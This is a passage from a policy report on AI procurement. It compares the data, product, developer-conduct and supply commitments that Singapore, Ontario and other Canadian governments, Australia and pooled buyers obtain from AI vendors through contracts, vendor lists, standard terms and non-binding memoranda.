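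Tan gave no tier or separate deadline for government vendors, although the government gave other groups precise targets. For example, owners of critical infrastructure have until the end of 2027 to reach the highest tier for their supporting business systems.

The rule applies to those vendors through government purchasing. A software company needs the mark to run a sensitive government database, but not to sell only to restaurants. The government could introduce this requirement fairly quickly because the mark already existed, with defined tiers and a way to certify companies. It did not have to negotiate a security clause with each vendor.

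The rule's effect on AI developers depends on who signs the contract, because the mark covers an organisation's own security. If a reseller supplies a frontier model, the reseller may need the mark while the developer does not, unless GovTech adds a flow-down clause extending the requirement to the developer. If the developer signs directly and handles sensitive data, the requirement could affect how it secures some of its own systems. That would be a modest commitment about the developer's conduct, but one that small buyers rarely obtain through an ordinary purchase.

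### Testing schemes that no vendor has to use

Singapore already has much of what it would need for a similar rule on AI testing. AI Verify, first released in 2022, is a framework for assessing an AI system against 11 governance principles, and the government has since extended it to generative AI. Project Moonshot is a free tool for running standard tests on language models and for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Both come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) or its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

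The two bodies also run the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which connects organisations that build or use generative AI with specialist testers, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. The same month, the government announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, as Roy Choudhury (2026) reported in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. The AI Verify Foundation has since launched the scheme with a first group of firms.

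All of this is voluntary, and no minister has announced a rule that vendors must pass an AI test before selling to the government. The accreditation scheme would not be enough to support such a rule. It certifies that a firm is competent to test, not that any product is safe. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* warns buyers that a test covers only an agreed set of risks at one moment and excludes later updates. A developer could therefore replace the model the day after a successful test, so a purchasing rule would need to specify when a vendor must test again.

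The way Singapore buys AI creates a further difficulty. The sandbox tests applications, such as a hospital chatbot, as users will encounter them. When GovTech builds the application, a rule that applications must pass a test would apply to GovTech, not to the model's developer. The government's strategy update describes two existing tools, Litmus, which tests public-sector AI systems for safety risks before deployment, and Sentinel, which keeps them within set limits while they run. Like Pair Rome, these tools let officials check a model without the developer's help, but they do not show how the developer trained it.

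An international standard may be a better basis for a purchasing rule. According to EnterpriseSG, Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would set common methods for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI so that results from different testers can be compared. An agency could cite such a standard in a tender instead of writing its own test, and a developer might find it easier to meet one standard than a different test for every small government.

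### Why the government has held back

The government doesn't require AI audits, mainly because the tests aren't ready. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government would audit models available in Singapore against its voluntary governance framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, pointed to AI Verify, and said policy would change as standards matured. The strategy update adds that the government has found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first, though it "will not hesitate" to legislate where necessary and effective.

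In May, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. MDDI (2026) named no trigger and said it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents. In its July reply on high-risk AI, MDDI said it considers how people deploy a technology, what harm it could cause and whether existing measures work. It referred MPs to that answer when they asked again in August and September.

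The argument about immature standards is reasonable against an audit law but weaker against testing conditions in the government's own contracts. A compulsory but poor test would cost every company money and could give the public false confidence. In a contract, an agency can choose a test that suits one purchase, apply it to one vendor and change it at the next renewal. The home affairs ministry says it already requires audits of the predictive software it uses.

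Ministers have promised further action on frontier models but given few details. In March, Minister Josephine Teo promised to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems, including frontier models (Teo, 2026, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). She added that local action would not be enough, because only a handful of countries develop the most advanced models. In September, she suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). As of 4 November, the government was still developing safeguards and standards for AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). None of these statements committed the government to a new condition for companies that sell it frontier models.

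### The duties by kind of commitment

The table sorts the vendor duties that Singapore's government has described, along with the voluntary schemes and agreements closest to them.

| Commitment | What the vendor would do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep none of the government's data; accept limits on training with it | Contract clauses for company-run models, reproduced by Giam |
| Data | Encrypt data, restrict access and, for some data, meet residency rules | Expected or required according to sensitivity, as MDDI described |
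| Product | Meet Cyber Trust Mark standards | Compulsory for vendors of critical systems and sensitive data, in stages from 2026 |
| Product | Submit predictive software to evaluation and audits | Home affairs ministry practice; contract terms unpublished |
| Product | Follow standards for secure development and safe use of AI coding tools | Applies to contracted software vendors, according to Lau |
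| Product | Test applications with AI Verify, Moonshot or an accredited firm | Voluntary |
| Developer conduct | Work with the government on model testing; share information about incidents | Non-binding agreements and company statements |
| Supply | No public commitment; replaceable models reduce the need for one | No known duty |

Singapore has sought to shape AI developers' conduct mainly outside its purchasing contracts. In June 2026 IMDA signed an MOU with Microsoft to jointly develop ways of testing AI models, including how safely they work in different languages. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that IMDA saw value in giving trusted partners early access to powerful models, so that these partners could strengthen their defences before attackers had the same tools.

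Four months later, the digital ministry signed an MOU with Anthropic that covers safety testing and public-sector use. Young and Yeo report that the MOU does not give Singapore access to frontier models before their commercial release. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the company would tell governments about incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves Anthropic to judge which incidents are concerning and how soon to report them.

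## What Canadian provinces ask of AI vendors

Ontario governs its purchases of AI through a cabinet directive, a statute whose AI provisions are not yet in force, and vendor lists that a central agency sets up. The directive and the statute put duties on public bodies, while vendors take on duties through the lists.

### Ontario's directive on AI

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024. Every ministry and provincial agency must follow it, and it covers AI that they buy, build or use for free online. It does not apply to hospitals, school boards, universities or municipalities, although the province invites other organisations to use its principles.

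Unlike New Zealand's framework, the directive is compulsory. A ministry that wants an exemption must make a business case to the Management Board of Cabinet, the committee that issued the directive.

Before using AI in a policy, programme or service, a ministry must document the problem it wants to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It then identifies the risks, assigns a risk level, applies controls proportionate to it and keeps the assessment up to date. It reports its uses of AI and their risks each year to the ministry responsible for procurement, and helps that ministry publish a list of uses. If members of the public deal directly with an AI system or AI is involved in a decision about them, the ministry must tell them and give them somewhere to ask questions, but they gain no new right of appeal.

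None of these duties mentions vendors, but a ministry needs its vendor's help to meet some of them. It cannot keep a risk assessment current if the vendor replaces the model without notice, or give people a meaningful explanation of a decision if the vendor won't explain the product. The province's chief information security officer must also ensure that security is considered during AI procurement and that ministries put suitable controls in place. A ministry therefore has good reason to demand technical documents, security tests and notice of changes. The directive includes no template clauses and leaves each ministry to turn these needs into contract terms.

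The procurement ministry told the Auditor General of Ontario that it was formalising what it expects of vendors on testing, transparency and documentation. The auditor had not verified this. The directive requires a review at least every two years, so the first would be due around December 2026.

### A statute without AI regulations

The *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* could extend similar duties beyond the ministries. Its definition of a public sector entity includes hospitals, universities, municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies. Cabinet could prohibit these bodies from using AI in particular ways, and the minister could set technical standards for the AI they use. A technical standard would affect vendors much as Singapore's Cyber Trust Mark does, because a hospital bound by the standard would have little reason to buy a product that failed it.

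Even then, a breach might have mild consequences. Under Ontario's Act, failure to comply does not invalidate a decision, and the Act creates no private duty of care on which an injured person could sue.

The two existing regulations took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page. The cyber security regulation requires hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it. A hospital may learn of a breach in a vendor's system only if the vendor tells it, so the rule gives hospitals a reason to require prompt notice from vendors in their contracts. The other regulation requires school boards to notify families when a board shares a student's personal information with an outside software application. There was still no sign of an AI regulation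 by early December.

### What the privacy and human rights commissions add

In January 2026 Ontario's privacy commissioner and human rights commission published joint principles on AI. They also sent the head of the public service the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026), which compares the principles with the public service's AI directive.

The principles are more specific than the directive about evidence. The directive calls for AI systems to be "reliable and valid", while the commissions want institutions to check performance independently, in the conditions where they will use the system, rather than rely on a vendor's assurances. Unlike the directive, the principles also address vendors directly. Vendors should design and describe their systems so that an institution can understand how they work and why they produce particular outputs.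 An institution should be able to compile an account of each system, which can include the type of model, how the developer gathered and labelled the training data, and records of failures.

An Ontario ministry could test a frontier model on its own cases without anyone's permission. An account of the training data is much harder to get, since developers usually treat it as a trade secret and a reseller may not have it. The commissions offer the principles as guidance, so a vendor that refuses to provide it breaks no rule. But both commissions oversee laws that bind public institutions, and a ministry that ignored their guidance could find it harder to answer a later privacy or discrimination complaint.

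### How a vendor list becomes a gate

Supply Ontario attaches conditions to entry on a vendor-of-record list, so a vendor that wants to be listed has to compete on the agency's terms.

The AI scribe competition awarded up to 53 of its 530 points for accepting the agency's standard contract, more than twice as many as for accurate notes, and vendors lost points if they asked for revisions. The approved vendors averaged 47, which suggests that most accepted nearly everything. A small company hoping to sell to thousands of Ontario doctors has a strong reason to accept the terms, while Microsoft or OpenAI would have less to lose by refusing.

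Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* describes the conditions for AI scribe vendors. Vendors may not train models on patient information, even after removing identifying details, unless the training solely benefits the clinician using the tool. They must delete visit notes once the clinician has moved them to the patient's record. They must have independent professionals assess security threats and privacy risks, and their software must warn the user if it fails to process part of a conversation. If a vendor shuts its product down, clinicians must still be able to access their data and switch to another provider without disruption.

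Vendors must keep health information in Canada unless they notify the buyer and the user, comply with privacy law, and use a cloud provider whose security meets at least the standard required of the vendors. The cloud provider condition works somewhat like a flow-down clause, because it sets a requirement for the vendor's supplier. Supply Ontario describes no similar condition for the developer of the language model used in an AI scribe.

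The agency also asked for a recognised security certificate, but the auditor found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted one. Supply Ontario has since amended all current scribe contracts to require an annual security audit report. It has also agreed to set minimum scores in future AI competitions and to require the results of bias tests, but it rejected the auditor's advice to give security and accuracy more weight.

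The lists' effect depends on who has to use them. Ministries must use some lists, including the one for Microsoft's reseller. The Government of Ontario's *Broader Public Sector Procurement Directive* (2026) instructs hospitals, school boards, universities and colleges to use existing lists "whenever possible and appropriate". The instruction applies to new purchases worth C$139,000 or more, and is compulsory only where the ministry that funds the institution has legal power to direct the institution. An institution that wants to buy elsewhere files a report with that ministry 45 days before going to market, and can then proceed even if the ministry objects.

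The directive does not cover family doctors who run their own practices, so the province relies on persuasion. OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, offers them guidance on choosing a scribe and points them to discounted prices for the listed scribes. Supply Ontario advertises these scribes as "safe, secure, and vetted". A doctor who reads this would probably overestimate how much the agency checked.

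A list of approved vendors can also keep weak conditions in place. The scribe arrangement runs until April 2028, with an option for one more year. When Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list in January, only vendors not already on it could apply. The agency could require more of the new vendors, but the original ones did not have to compete again.

### Price, local jobs and the exclusion of American companies

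Ontario asks its buyers to pursue several goals that compete with safety. Its directive for hospitals and schools requires them to give price the "maximum justifiable weighting" and says they should keep pass-fail criteria to a minimum, to avoid disqualifying bids unnecessarily. Both instructions suit routine purchases such as office furniture, but they discourage a hospital from setting the kind of firm safety threshold that the auditor recommended. The hospital must also finalise its contract on the form it released with the tender, so it may struggle to add an AI clause after choosing a winner. However, the directive limits most new contracts to two years, so buyers have frequent chances to ask for new terms.

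The Government of Ontario's *Buy Ontario Procurement Directive* sets out which businesses public bodies should prefer when buying services. For a service worth less than C$139,000, they should prefer Ontario businesses wherever feasible. Between C$139,000 and C$368,000, they should prefer Canadian businesses. Above that, they should favour businesses from Ontario's trading partners and give some weight to domestic criteria, within the limits of trade agreements. Preference for domestic businesses is common across Canada. Kervin (2026), in *Support for Canadian AI is already part of public-sector policies*, reported a KPMG survey in which 76% of public servants said their organisation's policy favoured Canadian AI firms whenever possible.

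The same directive excludes American businesses from new procurements of any value. It defines them as companies with headquarters in the United States and fewer than 250 full-time employees in Canada, and it counts a subsidiary as American if its parent is. A public body may still buy from such a company in two cases:

- the company is the only viable source and the purchase cannot wait
- the contract is for services, and the company commits to having at least 90% of the staff who deliver them in Canada

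Either exception needs approval from a deputy minister or someone of similar rank. The exclusion does not apply to existing vendor lists or to contract extensions that the original agreement provided for.

These definitions favour large American companies over small ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each employ far more than 250 people in Canada, so the exclusion does not cover them. A company with 250 full-time employees in Ontario counts as an Ontario business, wherever its headquarters are, and can receive the local preference. A specialist American developer with 40 Canadian staff would be excluded regardless of how carefully it tested its models.

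### Buying an American frontier model anyway

Ontario's government already relied heavily on American AI when the auditor examined it. In September 2025, five of six key systems came from Microsoft, Google or a combination of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The sixth, the identity-checking service, came from the Canadian payments company Interac.

Despite the exclusion, ministries can still buy these models in several ways, most simply through Microsoft's volume licence. Supply Ontario has extended its agreement with Microsoft for up to three years from about October 2026, according to CanadaBuys' *Microsoft Select Plus Reseller*, a tender notice that closed in May 2026. Supply Ontario was seeking a new reseller to handle the licences. The previous reseller was CDW Canada, according to Supply Ontario's *Microsoft Select Plus Reseller Vendor of Record* (2023). Because CDW Canada has an American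 parent, it would have needed at least 250 Canadian employees, or an exception, to win again.

AI vendors can also reach Ontario ministries through cloud services. Supply Ontario's *Tender-8121* shows that the province's cloud list, first set up in 2020, now runs until September 2027. In *Innovate + Optimize with Ontario Procurement Vehicles*, the Canadian reseller Compugen advertises Microsoft's Azure cloud, which carries OpenAI's models, under this list. Because the list already exists, a ministry can buy from it without triggering the exclusion. Schools and health bodies have further options, including a cloud agreement from the buying organisation OECM, whose suppliers include IBM Canada and the American reseller Carahsoft.

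A Canadian reseller could apparently also offer an American model in a new competition. The Buy Ontario directive takes a bidder's parent company into account, but it has no matching rule for the company that made the software a reseller offers.

Buying directly from a developer is harder. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to state that it had 250 full-time employees in Canada or qualify for an exception. A ministry would have difficulty claiming that the developer was the only viable source if a cloud provider on an existing list sold the same model. The staffing exception is also poorly suited to hosted models, because delivering one takes few people.

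The exclusion therefore does little to stop Ontario from using American frontier models, but it pushes the province towards intermediaries. A policy meant to put pressure on American business has made Ontario less likely to negotiate a contract directly with a developer, which is when it could most easily ask for promises about how the developer tests and secures its models.

### Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta

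Quebec was the only other province with a published AI strategy for its public sector in September 2025, according to the auditor. Its firmest conditions on vendors come from its law on access to information and privacy in public bodies, which Law 25 strengthened. A public body generally needs a written contract to give a contractor personal information without the consent of the people concerned. The contract must ensure that the contractor uses the information only for the work and does not keep it afterwards. The contractor must promptly report any breach of confidentiality and let the public body check its compliance. The public body must also assess the privacy risks before it acquires a system that handles personal information or sends such information outside Quebec.

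These terms apply to an AI vendor as they would to a payroll company. They help Quebec's public bodies negotiate, because officials can truthfully say that the law does not allow them to drop the clause. But the terms protect only personal information and don't cover the quality of a model or how its developer behaves.

British Columbia attaches a standard privacy schedule to government contracts involving personal information. The schedule requires contractors to secure the information and to return or destroy it when the province tells them to. In February 2025, the province also blocked government networks and devices from accessing an AI website with reported privacy and security problems. Ontario warned its staff about the site that month and blocked it in March.

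Alberta's privacy act requires public bodies to assess the privacy risks of some projects and sets notice rules for automated systems. These duties stay with the public body unless it passes them on to a vendor by contract. Saskatchewan's November bill would make people disclose some uses of AI, as Kervin reported, but it is not about government purchasing.

### What the federal government does differently

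Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a stronger tool, but it covers only software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. Before using such a system, a federal department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

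Under the federal directive, the government must also keep the right to access and test proprietary software when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and the right to authorise outsiders to examine the software. Vendors must agree to these terms to get the contract. None of Ontario's published AI rules contains an equivalent right. The directive does not bind provinces, but a province could copy the clause. The clause would be less useful for a general assistant that drafts emails, because that use usually involves no administrative decision.

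Since 2019 the federal purchasing department has also kept a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, which had to show competence in AI ethics as well as technical skill. More recently Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, approved a short list of suppliers for generative AI tools. The Logic reported that this list included IBM, Microsoft, OpenText and two smaller bidders, and that the agency planned to reopen it so others, such as the Canadian developer Cohere, could qualify. Provinces do not have to buy from either list or adopt its conditions.

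### The duties by kind of commitment

| Commitment | What the vendor would do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep Copilot Chat data in Canada and closed to other organisations | Ontario's agreement with Microsoft |
| Data | Not train on patient information; store it in Canada, with exceptions; delete notes after use | Condition of Ontario's scribe list |
| Data | Use personal information only for the contract; not keep it afterwards; report breaches; allow checks | Quebec law, through the contract |
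| Data | Secure personal information and return or destroy it on request | British Columbia's standard contract schedule |
| Product | Obtain independent threat and privacy assessments; warn users of missing speech | Condition of Ontario's scribe list |
| Product | Supply a security audit report every year | Current scribe contracts, according to Supply Ontario |
| Product | Explain how the system works and why it produces its outputs | Recommended by Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions |
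| Product | Let the government access and test proprietary software | Federal contracts for automated decisions only |
| Developer conduct | Nothing specific; the commissions' principles suggest records of training data | No duty |
| Supply | Preserve access to data and allow a smooth switch if the product closes | Condition of Ontario's scribe list |

Ontario sets its most detailed conditions for vendors of AI scribes, many of them small companies that need the province's approval to reach its doctors. Microsoft supplies far more of the government's own AI, but the only promises from Microsoft that the auditor describes are about data.

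## What AI contracts and memoranda commit vendors to

When an agency buys a frontier model without negotiating, it accepts the vendor's standard terms. A government with a negotiating team starts from the same terms but may get better ones, as the Dutch government did from Microsoft. The standard terms are also a baseline for judging what officials have won, because vendors give every business customer some of the safeguards that governments announce.

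### What the standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and were still in force on 23 November 2026, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's main business contract is its Services Agreement. ConductAtlas dates the current version 1 January 2026, and the clauses it quotes match the version OpenAI issued in May 2025.

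The large vendors all promise business customers not to train on their data. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers both users' inputs and the model's outputs. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI will not use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Under Microsoft's Product Terms as of 24 August 2026, its generative AI services will not use customer data to train a foundation model without the customer's documented instructions. Google's cloud terms have a similar restriction. In 2024, Josephine Teo told Singapore's Parliament that contracts limit the use of government data for training, a protection that business customers now get by default.

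A commitment not to retain data is harder to get. OpenAI may store a customer's content until the agreement ends and, with some exceptions, deletes it within 30 days afterward. Anthropic promises some customers zero data retention, but its *Service Specific Terms*, as of 7 November 2026, allow it to designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review what customers send to and receive from them. This overrides a zero-retention promise, even for customers who use the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

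Singapore's contracts for company-run models include non-retention clauses. If Anthropic designated a model that Singapore's officials were using as one that requires data retention, the government would have to negotiate an exception, accept the retention, or switch models. An exception can weaken the developer's own safety monitoring, because a developer that keeps no record of conversations will find it harder to notice somebody using its model to plan an attack.

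Some vendors also promise to store data in a particular place. Under the Japanese edition of Google Cloud's service-specific terms (*サービス固有の規約*), customers of certain services can choose a region, and Google will store their data only there.

The vendors promise little about product quality. OpenAI warrants that its services will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not warrant that their answers are accurate. Its customers must decide whether the answers suit their purpose and must tell their users to check any facts. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for overseeing AI agents and for whatever the agents do on their behalf. These terms prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict.

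Microsoft shifts even more risk to customers when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The customer uses the service at its own risk and must cover Microsoft's losses from any resulting claim, including a claim that Microsoft designed the service negligently. The usual limits on liability do not apply to this duty. A health agency that added Copilot to its emergency dispatch system would take on this duty.

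All these companies also restrict what customers may do with a model, and such restrictions led to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic in 2026. Microsoft's customers must follow its separate code of conduct for AI, and Microsoft may run automated checks for violations. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information about how they use its models. Customers have fewer rights to check on the developer. OpenAI will provide a copy of its latest independent security audit on request once a year, but the customer must keep it confidential. Anthropic's main terms include no audit right for customers.

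### How a vendor can change or end the service

Anthropic can end the contract for any reason, or change most of its terms, with 30 days' notice. It may suspend the service if, among other reasons, it reasonably believes that continuing would break the law or materially increase its costs. It accepts no liability for how a suspension affects the customer.

OpenAI's customers have somewhat more protection. The termination clause in the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement lets either side leave early only if the other goes out of business or fails to fix a serious breach within 30 days. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A ministry would struggle to retest a public service in that time. Neither the termination clause nor Anthropic's main terms set a notice period for retiring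 a single model.

Microsoft keeps its terms fixed during a subscription, except for terms covering new features. But it may change or withdraw a service in a country whose government subjects it to a requirement that businesses there do not generally face, for example if the requirement makes it a hardship to continue. Customers would get back only what they had paid in advance. A small country considering an AI statute has to take the risk of withdrawal into account. That risk seems lower with a condition in a purchasing contract, since Microsoft would have agreed to it.

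When a vendor breaks a promise, the customer may recover little. Both OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. An agency that had paid US$10,000 in that period could usually recover no more than that, however much damage the breach did. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service. Its customers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area must take disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, under Californian law, so a New Zealand ministry would probably not pursue a US$10,000 claim.

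### Clauses written for public buyers

Public bodies have written their own clauses to replace or supplement terms like these. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which helps federal agencies buy technology, published version 2.0 of its AI model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's model clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The agency also offers a complete contract for AI delivered over the internet, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*.

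Under Version 1 of this template, any terms that the vendor tries to impose by having a public servant click "I agree" are unenforceable, and additional terms apply only if the agency accepts them in writing. The service must be fit for the purpose stated in the contract. The vendor must keep inputs and outputs confidential and may not merge them into an AI system unless the contract allows it.

The Digital Transformation Agency has also included a stronger supply commitment than OpenAI or Anthropic offers. The vendor must provide the service for a fixed period, and the agency can extend the contract at its own discretion, normally at the same price. If a security incident stops the agency from using the service as intended, it does not have to pay for the time affected.

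The AI section has clauses on information about the underlying model, training data, testing, explanations, incident notices and a "circuit breaker" for stopping the system. An optional clause requires the vendor to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The clauses cover many of the subjects that New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation lists as headings, so a New Zealand agency could adapt Australia's wording. *Legal update no. 327*, from the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), advises that agencies can use the model clauses in other agreements if they tailor them.

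Vendors' lawyers have found problems with the Australian clauses. The law firm JWS (2025) argued that they overlook the buyer's role. An agency may control the data that goes into a system, which makes it hard for the vendor to check quality or keep the required records. The clauses are also optional. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* adds that vendors have to monitor their own supply chains for banned AI systems and may not currently do so in a way an auditor could check.

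European public buyers can use model clauses for AI, including a version for high-risk systems. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) define the supplier as whoever provides the AI system to the public organisation, so a reseller that provides the system takes on the supplier's duties. The draft also defines a "substantial modification" as a change after delivery that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is broader than the reporting duty in New Zealand's published Marketplace terms, but a new AI model that did the same job slightly worse might still not qualify.

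An update on 5 March 2025 mostly tightened references to the EU's AI Act. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complained that the accompanying commentary did little to explain how to apply the clauses or fit them into the rest of a contract. That is a serious gap for a small buyer, which may have no specialist lawyer. Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* cautions that the clauses are voluntary and that even the light version may be excessive for some systems.

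### How the GovAI Coalition pools small buyers

In 2023 officials in San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use in their AI products, and the companies were reluctant to answer. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city's privacy staff raised this with other governments, which had the same concerns. San José proposed working together, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November. On 13 March 2024 the group published its first templates, including the AI FactSheet.

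The GovAI Coalition's clauses on fact sheets and bias are part of a standard vendor agreement. By August 2025, its more than 850 member agencies had submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which let other agencies buy on the terms one agency has negotiated (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

Pooling helps small buyers by spreading the cost of drafting, so a town without a technology lawyer can use clauses that a larger city's lawyers have worked on. It also means a vendor risks more sales by refusing. A vendor that rejects one town's unusual question loses one small sale, but if hundreds of agencies ask the same question, the vendor has a reason to prepare one answer for all of them.

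The Coalition still has much less bargaining power than its membership suggests. Joining does not commit an agency to buy anything or to insist on the template. Each agency signs its own contract and can drop a clause when a vendor objects, so a vendor that expects this can wait for the agency to give in. A mandatory framework agreement would put more pressure on vendors, but governments would lose some freedom to choose.

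Standard terms can also make pooling harder. Under the May 2025 agreement, neither OpenAI nor its customer may make public statements about it without the other's written permission. Disclosure laws may require a government to publish a contract anyway, but a cautious official might not volunteer it to a neighbouring province about to negotiate with the same company.

### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

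On 1 April 2026 Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding. Australia is a bigger customer than New Zealand, Singapore or any Canadian province, so the memorandum gives some indication of what those governments might get.

The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of its MOU with Anthropic, which is about two pages long. The MOU provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" on frontier safety with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and of risks to safety and national security. It does not specify which findings Anthropic will share and when, or whether Australia will see a model before its release.

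In its announcement, Anthropic said it would share its findings on capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, neither of which the signed MOU specifically mentions. It compared the deal to its arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, which it said had included early access. The Australian ministers were more restrained, describing the company's "intent" to work with the institute on understanding advanced AI (Ayres and Charlton, 2026, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*).

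The data provisions cover the use of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models, to study AI's effects on the Australian economy. They are not about protecting government data. Anthropic said it would share the index data with the government. It also announced A$3 million in partnerships with research institutions, mostly as credits for using Claude.

Under the MOU, Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres, but none of the MOU's wording on frontier safety is as definite. The ministers' press release also gave more space to investment, skills and research than to safety.

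The MOU between the Australian Government and Anthropic is a non-binding statement of intent, "not intended to have legal effect". It does not commit either side to future arrangements, and it gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing. The lack of preference is fair to competing vendors, but it also means that signing the MOU does not help Anthropic win a contract, and ignoring it would not automatically lose the company one. The two sides may make separate arrangements, which could be binding.

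A government also needs people to carry out an MOU. On 25 May, almost eight weeks after the signing, the Australian Government (2026) described its AI Safety Institute as "currently being established". It did so in an overview of a separate MOU with Britain, under which the two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks. A government with few technical staff may get better findings from another government's safety institute than from the developer.

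Singapore's 2026 memoranda of understanding with Microsoft and Anthropic are the closest equivalents among the smaller buyers. New Zealand's officials plan to sign strategic agreements with AI suppliers, and these could take the same form.

### Why a reseller cannot deliver what the developer has not promised

Suppose a province buys Claude from a local reseller, which gets it from Anthropic. The province asks for six months' notice before the service ends. The reseller could sign that clause, but if Anthropic ended its contract on 30 days' notice, the reseller could not keep the model running. It could only pay compensation, if it had the money. A careful reseller will therefore refuse the clause or promise only as much notice as Anthropic has promised it.

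The flow-down problem is that the buyer needs every company in the chain to accept the same duty, but the company that matters most is furthest from the buyer. The large vendors' terms make this distance explicit. Anthropic's service terms disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms that carry its models and warn that changes to those platforms may affect customers. Microsoft accepts no responsibility for other companies' products that customers obtain through its services, and leaves those products to their publishers' terms.

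Duties on the customer pass down the supply chain much more easily. The reseller Carahsoft supplies Anthropic's models to American public buyers under terms that repeat Anthropic's instructions to check outputs and its ban on building competing products. Anthropic can insist on these terms because a reseller that refused them could not sell its models, while the reseller has no similar leverage over Anthropic.

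Flow-down works when a powerful company imposes it on its own suppliers. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, effective 1 January 2026, requires OpenAI to bind the companies that process customer data for it to duties comparable to its own. OpenAI remains liable for their failures, within the agreement's liability limits. Flow-down is therefore an ordinary legal technique that frontier developers already use for data, but a small buyer will have difficulty getting a reseller to bind a developer in the same way.

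The Digital Transformation Agency's template makes the vendor fully responsible for its whole supply chain. An agency may review that chain at any time, ask about the vendor's contracts with third parties and, after a review, order the vendor to stop using a supplier. This gives an agency real power over a vendor that can use several models. But if a product depends on one developer's model, ordering the vendor to remove that developer would end the service.

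### Where binding texts cover developer conduct

The table compares the three types of text. Australia's and the GovAI Coalition's clauses bind a vendor only after it signs a contract that includes them.

| Commitment | Standard terms (binding) | Clauses for public buyers (binding once signed) | Australia–Anthropic MOU (not binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No training on customer data without permission; OpenAI deletes content after the contract ends | Inputs and outputs stay confidential and out of AI systems unless the contract allows otherwise (Australia) | Use of Anthropic's economic data; nothing on protecting government data |
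| Product | OpenAI's service matches its documentation; Anthropic gives no warranty of accuracy | Fitness for purpose and a circuit breaker (Australia); accurate fact sheet and control of bias (GovAI Coalition) | Exploring uses in the public service |
| Developer conduct | Yearly copy of OpenAI's security audit; Anthropic's compliance with applicable law | Supply-chain reviews; optional AI management standard (Australia) | Technical exchanges on capabilities and risks |
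| Supply | 30 days' notice if Anthropic ends the contract | Fixed term, with extensions at the buyer's choice (Australia) | Nothing |

The binding texts mostly cover data and the product, while the most direct language on frontier risks is in the MOU. The exceptions suggest where a buyer might obtain more from vendors.

OpenAI promises customers security measures that protect the service and their data. If it materially weakens those measures as a whole, customers may terminate within five business days. If it breaches them, customers can claim some indirect losses that the agreement otherwise excludes, though usually still within the 12-month cap. The measures would not necessarily cover a laboratory computer holding an unreleased model.

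Another exception is Anthropic's promise to comply with all laws that apply to providing its services. If a foreign law required the company to test its models or report incidents, a customer in New Zealand could argue that violating that law also breached the contract. The argument might fail, because a law about training a model is not obviously a law about providing a service. If it succeeded, a country with no AI statute could get some of the benefit of another country's law.

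Australia's optional management standard comes closer to regulating conduct, since it covers how a company runs its AI work. The standard could apply to the people who train and test the model if the vendor is also the developer, but if the vendor is a reseller, meeting it may only show that the reseller is well organised. A company with a good management system can still decide to release a dangerous model.

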